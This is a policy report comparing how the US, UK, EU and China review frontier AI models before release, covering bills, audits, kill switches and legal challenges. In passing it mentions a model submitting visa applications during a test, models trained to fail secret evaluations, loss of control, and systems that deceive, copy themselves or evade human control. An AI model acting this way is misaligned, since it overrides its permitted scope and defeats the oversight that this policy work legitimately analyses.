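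Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's main job is to implement the accord, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own standards body.

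The task force took its first action before it had adopted a charter. It acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The charter followed in mid-October, Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force then started work on a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

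In early December, the task force and the six companies agreed that by December 31 each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

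The task force has not announced any role in examining models before release. That could change, because its chair oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. For now, the task force deals with incidents and the companies' internal controls. An auditor hired under the accord will report to the company's board and has no stated duty to share its findings with the NSA or CAISI.

### What the government could publish

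The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A list of hacking tasks would show which attacks American officials fear most, and perhaps which ones they cannot yet stop. A hostile government could use the list as a target when training its own model. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. If the threshold were also public, anyone could run the tests on released models to see which ones the NSA considers harmless.

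De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she asks officials to publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model will face review. She cites as a precedent export control rules, which for decades have publicly specified, by key length, which encryption products need a licence, while the government's methods of assessing those products stayed secret.

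The comparison is limited because a company knows a key length from its own design but can learn how well a model hacks only by testing it, and the official test has to stay secret. De Mooy proposes a public screen based on computing power or broad capabilities, followed by the classified benchmark. The screen would have the weaknesses of any computing threshold, including missing some small models, but most developers would at least know that they have nothing to prepare for.

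The case for secrecy is much weaker for deadlines and procedure, which would teach an adversary nothing about hacking. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power to restrict it. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, from approval to restriction, and give written reasons. The developer could appeal to another authority, and the public would see yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

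Officials might still want room to change the procedure while the tests are new. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts it needed, and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based". An agency in that position has good reason not to promise too much, but it could publish a provisional version of the procedure and revise it.

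Publishing the names of trusted partners might tell thieves where to find an unreleased model, but publishing the criteria for joining would not. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose a partner for its role in infrastructure or for its connections. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical president who gives one party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other, but it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. The worry about political favours extends beyond the left, as the James Madison Institute had raised a version of it in May.

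Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for the standards it uses to evaluate models. They argued that companies and the public needed clear rules instead of shifting instructions, and they wanted Congress to write those rules.

Secrecy also weakens one of the few rewards a voluntary review can offer. De Mooy suggests that companies might take part so they can tell customers that a model has completed the government's security review. But a hospital buying that model could not know what officials had tested, or whether they had looked for anything besides hacking.

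## Bills that would make review compulsory

A general rule that developers must submit new models for review would need an act of Congress. Several members have proposed one, but none of their bills had become law by December 4, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group published that day, begins by noting that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

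### Government testing or approval before release

The oldest and most complete plan for a licensing system is S.5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced on December 19, 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, but its text shows in detail what compulsory approval could involve.

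S.5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have had a year to design a test of whether a model raises chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline. The baseline was a person's ability to create such a threat without a frontier model.

A developer planning a release would have run the test on its own model and sent the office the results. The under secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days to decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce those risks. If it had not, the under secretary could prohibit the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

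Officials would have relied heavily on the developer's own results. They could demand more material, but the bill did not require them to run the model themselves. It banned the release of any model that the under secretary had prohibited, but did not clearly require developers to wait while a review was under way. The Commerce Secretary could have set a waiting period by regulation. Without one, a developer might have published a model's weights the day after giving notice.

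A developer that lost would have received an explanation. It could then have asked for a second review and appealed to the Commerce Secretary, with a limit of 90 days for each. The same department would have handled every step. A developer that used both routes in turn could have waited 280 days, including the five days officials had to announce the result of each review but not the time the developer spent improving the model.

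The sponsors barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the listed weapons and cyber risks, which partly addresses the fear that a licensing office would come to police a model's politics. They also counted releasing an open-source model as deployment, whereas the current voluntary framework reportedly exempts open-weight models.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, S.2938, would make the Energy Department responsible for the review. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it as a mandatory federal review, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 29, 2025. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and long experience with nuclear weapons, though the government's best hackers work at the NSA. The department would have 90 days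 from enactment to set up the testing programme, whereas Biden's 2024 memorandum gave agencies 210 days just to produce a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests.

S.2938 penalises developers for staying out of the programme, but a company that took part and did badly would still have met its obligation. The bill therefore gives officials less control over the release than S.5616 does, though it gives them much more information.

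Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center a model's weights, and any software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop the process for deciding which capabilities count as dangerous. The board would include government appointees, independent experts and experts affiliated with AI companies. Members could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers.

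After 21 days, the developer could release the model whatever the NSA had found. The NSA would share security guidance, which the bill describes as voluntary, but the penalty for late access would depend on it. A developer that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the guidance, and the NSA would have no deadline for writing it. Before starting a case, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over.

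The most useful part of Warner's bill for critical infrastructure may be its test-bed. Infrastructure operators and their software suppliers could use it to find out what a new model can do to their systems before the model's public release. The bill would require the NSA to set up a process for admitting them, while the June executive order leaves the choice of partners to the government and the developer. The drafting needs some work, because the bill would require the NSA to run the test-bed with resources provided under Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 21, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*.

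Warner later tried to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board, which would get access to models 45 days before release. He sought to pass it without a recorded vote, which the Senate allows if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected and blocked the bill. Warner vowed to keep pushing it, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). We can't infer from one objection how many senators would have voted for the bill. Even a senator who wanted federal rules might have had reason to object, because passing the bill this way would have skipped the committee stage, where members can amend it.

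Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would replace voluntary review with mandatory review. Its sponsors introduced it on September 18, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal is stricter than any of these. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. Because the testing rule covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to a developer's internal work, where the July break-in at Hugging Face began. The rule would also need an exception for the tests, since they involve using the system.

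### Disclosure, outside audits and emergency orders

Members of the House have concentrated on making developers explain their precautions and pay outsiders to check them. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments of each new model on or before the day of its release. As under Biden's 2023 order, a developer could still release a model if its report was alarming.

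The draft would establish CAISI in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, but the section establishing it would expire after three years. CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to evaluate regularly whether developers' precautions were adequate, as LawAI explains in its commentary on the draft. One clause would bar any government from regulating a developer's activity using information the developer gave CAISI about it. That might make developers more candid, but it would also make it harder to act on what they revealed. The clause is also hard to reconcile with another, under which CAISI's director must refer matters arising from the audits to the Attorney General.

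Some in the industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte's next version, the FRONTIER Act, kept the private auditors and added a power to stop a model. He and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin argues that it burdens only the few companies building the most advanced models. The bill had not passed as of December.

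The emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new one. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

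How often the Secretary could use this power depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a finished model that could help someone make a nerve agent presents such a risk today, even if nobody is trying to make one. But a judge who gave "imminent" its everyday meaning might want evidence of an actual plot or an escaping model, and the power would then rarely apply to an unreleased model.

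The Secretary also has to learn of the danger in time. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an auditor who could access their records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A developer that had spent $2 billion on AI would only need a yearly audit of whether it was following its own framework. It could finish and release a dangerous model between audits, and the Secretary might learn of the problem from the report published on the day of release.

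Developers would hire the auditors, who might therefore hesitate to upset them. To counter this, the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether the private auditors were still independent of the industry.

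*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident, such as theft of the weights or loss of control of the model, must be reported even if no harm has occurred. The commentary's main criticism is that the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

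A kill switch would make an emergency order easier to carry out. After the July break-in, House members unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act. In September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to speed up a similar bill, but the Senate blocked the attempt, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. That bill would make developers of advanced systems install an emergency shut-off. A switch would not work on models whose weights people have already downloaded.

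### Permission to develop

The Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, would apply to development, long before there is anything to release. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. People who expect such a system to escape its makers' control have good reason to want the law to apply this early, because a review of the finished model could come too late.

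Under a rule of this kind, officials have to identify a forbidden system before they can test it. They would have to either ban some projects that would have turned out harmless, or wait for signs of danger during training and then order the developer to stop. The second option resembles the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, which can apply during development. Like the other bills, H.R. 10538 had not become law by December.

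### How the main bills compare

Five of the proposals would work as follows.

| | S.5616 (2024) | S.2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | S.5061 (Warner) | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing body | New office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department | NSA | CAISI and licensed private auditors | Commerce Department and licensed private auditors |
| Trigger | Plan to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Plan to release a model with dangerous capabilities | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | For an order, an imminent catastrophic risk at any stage |
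| Deadline | 90 days for a review | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | Access at least 21 days before release | Report due by the day of release | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
| Ground for refusal | Insufficiently reduced WMD or cyber risk | Failure to take part | None | None | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order; wilful breach is a crime |
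| Appeal | Second review, then the Commerce Secretary | None specified | Developer can contest registration of its model | Government must sue to collect a penalty | Fast hearing, then federal court |
| Names WMD | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Names critical infrastructure as a concern | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day. The minimum fine in Warner's bill is less than 1 percent of that daily revenue, while the maximum fine for defying an order under the FRONTIER Act is almost three-quarters of it.

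The dangers a bill names would also affect what reviewers could do. The FRONTIER Act covers a model's help with a cyber weapon and cyberattacks it carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An attack that poisoned a city's water could qualify, but one that stopped card payments across the country for two days might not, because most of the cost would be lost business. Warner's bill would cover both, since it refers to risks to "national economic security". It doesn't name weapons of mass destruction, though a model that could help build one would surely pose a serious risk to public safety.

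The bills also differ on whether a model's benefits should count. Under S.5616, officials would have asked only whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would ask whether the precautions are good enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model that greatly speeds up vaccine research but slightly helps people who want to make pathogens might pass under the FRONTIER Act but fail under S.5616.

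### The September negotiations in the Senate

In September, senators came closer to a bipartisan bill. Negotiators wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Courts usually enforce such duties after somebody has been hurt, so the power to block would have covered the period before release.

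Senators in the talks already disagreed about how far to go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), though the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. By September 16, Congress had almost no chance of passing anything before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. That day, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that the government must set binding standards because companies could not be trusted to write their own.

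Cruz, negotiating for the Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, for the Democrats, said on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up the bill until after the election. Trump and six AI companies signed their voluntary accord the same day, which gave anyone who preferred to avoid legislation an alternative to cite.

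Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own principles on October 7, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The next Congress could therefore start from several detailed texts, but the two parties had not agreed on one.

### Overriding state laws

Several of these proposals would also stop states from making their own rules. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, and the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws too. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk, and its sponsors were targeting laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.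 States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Cruz wants federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork, according to Biometric Update. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the main state laws and bills share core priorities and are inspiring a possible federal bill, so the patchwork is less chaotic than he suggests. Critics worry more that states would be unable to improve on a weak federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called an earlier proposal for a ten-year override "too blunt". The Senate removed that proposal from a bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. A deal may still be possible because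 companies might accept federal review in return for a single set of rules, although the FRONTIER Act would give them that without routine government approval before release.

### Free speech and prior restraint

Any law that lets officials stop a company from publishing a model will probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Opponents can cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a mathematician wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. A federal appeals panel held that source code can be expression, and struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion and provided too few safeguards. A developer could argue that model weights are expression too.

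*Bernstein* is a weak precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel also relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of model weights that way. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

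A developer might do better by arguing that the law restricts the model's answers, which look much more like speech, and that users have a right to receive them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but higher courts could easily disagree.

The free-speech objection seems stronger against tests for weapons than against tests for hacking, because officials would be judging a model's words, such as an explanation of how to keep a culture of a dangerous pathogen alive, rather than an action such as breaking into a test network. S.5616 would have let them ban a model because of its "outputs". The FRONTIER Act's definition weakens the objection by excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. The government would also argue that preventing mass deaths justifies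 an exception. In 1979, a federal judge accepted such an argument and temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

If a court treated a model as speech, banning its release would be a prior restraint, a government action that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such restraints are invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove its case, delay the film only briefly and get a prompt decision from a judge.

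S.5616 would do badly by that standard. It allowed a ban after a 90-day review, kept the appeal inside the Commerce Department, and did not provide for a quick court decision. The FRONTIER Act does better, since the Secretary has to justify the order and a federal court can review it. But the developer has to ask for the hearing, and a provisional order could keep the model off the market in the meantime. Warner's bill carries less risk than either, because the delay is fixed and no official decides whether the public may have the model.

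Supporters can also cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a permit system does not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards if officials ignore the content of the speech. A test of whether a model can open a circuit breaker might qualify for this exception, but one that scores its answers about viruses probably would not.

Even disclosure requirements can raise a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Developers might argue that having to publish their views on catastrophic risk is similar. The comparison is weaker for facts such as test scores, which courts more readily let governments make companies disclose.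 The House proposals also let developers withhold trade secrets and sensitive security details.

### Clear authority from Congress

Another objection to using the Defense Production Act to license AI models is that officials may not assume a major power without clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use the decades-old Clean Air Act to reshape the country's electricity supply. The sponsors of S.5616 acknowledged the gap in authority by citing testimony in their findings that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from frontier models.

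A statute that expressly lets a named official prohibit a release would answer most of this objection. Courts would still interpret its wording, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A judge might reject a Commerce Secretary's broad reading of "imminent" under the FRONTIER Act, for example. S.5616 was less open to such a challenge because it listed the risks and stated the power plainly. A general duty of care, like the one in the Senate draft, would leave more for judges to decide.

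The FRONTIER Act would also take some power away from the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use another law to avoid the procedure's hearing and time limits. An administration might still try to restrict the model under another law by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model away from a foreign government.

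## Review before release in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

The British government, like CAISI, tests frontier models only with developers' consent. The European Union and China have binding rules, but no security agency in either place decides whether a developer may release a model.

### The United Kingdom

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). More than 100 technical specialists at AISI test new models for dangers such as hacking ability and help with biological weapons. Developers give AISI access before release voluntarily. No law specifies which models they must submit, what kind of access they must provide or how long before release the tests must start. If AISI finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer and ministers, but it can't stop the release.

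In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British oversight of AI, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or halt their release, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also pointed out that nobody has to act when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

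AISI had already lost access once that autumn, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in late September to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

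The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI had gone 17 days without access, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An interruption that long would take up more than half of a 30-day review before release. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on October 12 that officials had spent weeks talking to the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

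### What Britain might make compulsory

The British government had agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to establish AISI in law, though mainly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. By November 2026, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

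Pressure for new powers grew after the summer. Ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Narayan did not rule out any options in a letter to the Commons committee on September 23.

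The government turned to a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at extending the bill's protections to AI risks, including systems that evade human control. They tabled an amendment on October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is officially meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation.

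Critics read the amendment as much broader. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a developer's model, the bill could cover the developer as a critical supplier. Smith also objects that Parliament would have almost no time to examine such a large change.

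Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would not create a general review before release. The power applies only when an essential service depends on the model, which usually happens after release. It could help with an ordinary model that runs a water plant, but it would do little about a new model that helps someone grow a pathogen, unless an essential service also used that model.

In early December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the leading developers are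 in the United States and China, so if Britain legislated alone, it might only lose access to their models.

That loss could be serious, because Britain uses these models for defence. In two pilot programmes, government teams used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, according to Narayan. But the September episode showed that Britain can lose early access without passing any law. A statutory right to test might not have prevented that loss, since American companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. They could have satisfied both by releasing later in Britain.

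### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Companies plan in advance how much computation to use, so they can give notice before training ends.

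Under Article 55, the developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The Act does not require the Commission's permission before release.

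The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every covered model:

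- The model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, for example by making the weapons much easier for novices to design or obtain.
- It could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- It could manipulate people on a large scale.

For each of these risks, the developer works out how harm might happen, tests the model and estimates the danger. It compares the result with risk levels it defined beforehand, usually in terms of what a model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It normally also has to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer can't find qualified ones.

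The developer chooses the risk levels and first judges whether its model is below them. The AI Office can challenge that judgement but may have little time to do so before release, because signatories only have to send it a full report by the day they put the model on the market. In some cases they can send an interim report by that day and the full one up to 15 business days later. The voluntary American review can therefore give officials more time with a model than the compulsory European process, although European officials can demand information earlier.

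The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model or have outside experts test it. It can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the earlier example, with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $150 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

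These powers are mainly useful after release. The Commission could try to use them sooner if an early notice or a leak alarmed it, but it would need evidence of a breach or a serious risk, and much of that evidence would be in a report it had not yet received.

The EU's AI Office is a market regulator and has no intelligence service to support it. The AI Act excludes national security, which EU treaties leave to member states. The Office therefore has no equivalent of the NSA's classified hacking benchmark, and in 2025 it sought outside contractors to help it test for weapons and cyber risks. A secret threshold would fit badly with the Act anyway, because companies that face large fines need to know what the law requires.

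### AI that protects critical infrastructure

The AI Act separately classifies some systems as "high-risk" based on their intended use. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027.

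The provider of such a system will have to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design it so people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and resistant to attack. Before selling it, the provider must check that it meets these requirements and sign a declaration. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this check itself, without an outside certifier, and registers the system with its national authority. National regulators can inspect the system later and order its withdrawal.

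Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An engineering firm that connected an ordinary model to a water plant could therefore become the provider. The firm would then have to show that the combination was safe, though the model's original developer would have to supply some information.

The EU AI Act's term "safety component" may not cover some AI that runs critical infrastructure. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure would endanger people, which seems to cover AI that sets the chlorine dose in a water supply. But the explanatory text describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as a system for monitoring water pressure. An operator could argue that AI running the pumps is excluded because it is part of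 normal operation, even though its failure could do more damage than a monitoring system's.

### China

Of the three, China has the strictest control over public release, but China did not design it mainly to address risks to critical infrastructure or help with weapons of mass destruction. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement to most public chatbots. The provider submits its documents to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which passes them to the national office.

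This process is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence. A provider normally completes it before opening the service to the public, and the rules set no deadline for the CAC to respond. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process.

A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, lists the 31 risks that the assessment covers. It became the basis for a national standard the following year. The risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The provider, or an assessor it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse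 at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put batches of questions to the models.

A pass rate is a reasonable way to check a chatbot's everyday answers, but a poor way to check whether it would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A model could fail 5 percent of the refusal questions and still pass, and one of those failures might be a useful answer about a nerve agent. The model is also tested with its safeguards on, so the results give little information about what someone could do with it after removing them.

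TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. Its list of 31 risks includes critical infrastructure only as a sensitive use in which a model's answers should be accurate and helpful, and the assessment does not test whether a model can break into a power grid. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons at more length, but it is guidance and has no approval procedure.

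The Interim Measures also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. The filing system therefore does not cover a laboratory's internal models. It apparently does not cover weights that a company publishes only for download either, because the rules apply to services. Chinese agencies may secretly examine models for security risks, but the public filing rules are not evidence that they do.

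### Sharing results between governments

Britain and the United States have shared this work most closely. They agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year their institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, including France and Japan, and several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software makes results easier to compare, though institutes can still choose different tasks or get different levels of access.

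Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A national body such as Germany's new institute can therefore add expertise and test models by agreement, but the AI Act does not let it hold up a release. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. According to Telecompaper, Britain's cyber bill would limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

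Governments can share test results more easily than they can accept each other's results in place of their own reviews. None of the rules described here lets a developer skip one government's process because another government has tested the model. European officials would learn almost nothing about a model's hacking ability from a pass in China's test of chatbot answers. They would learn much more from AISI's tests, but the AI Office would still have to decide whether the developer had met its duties under EU law.

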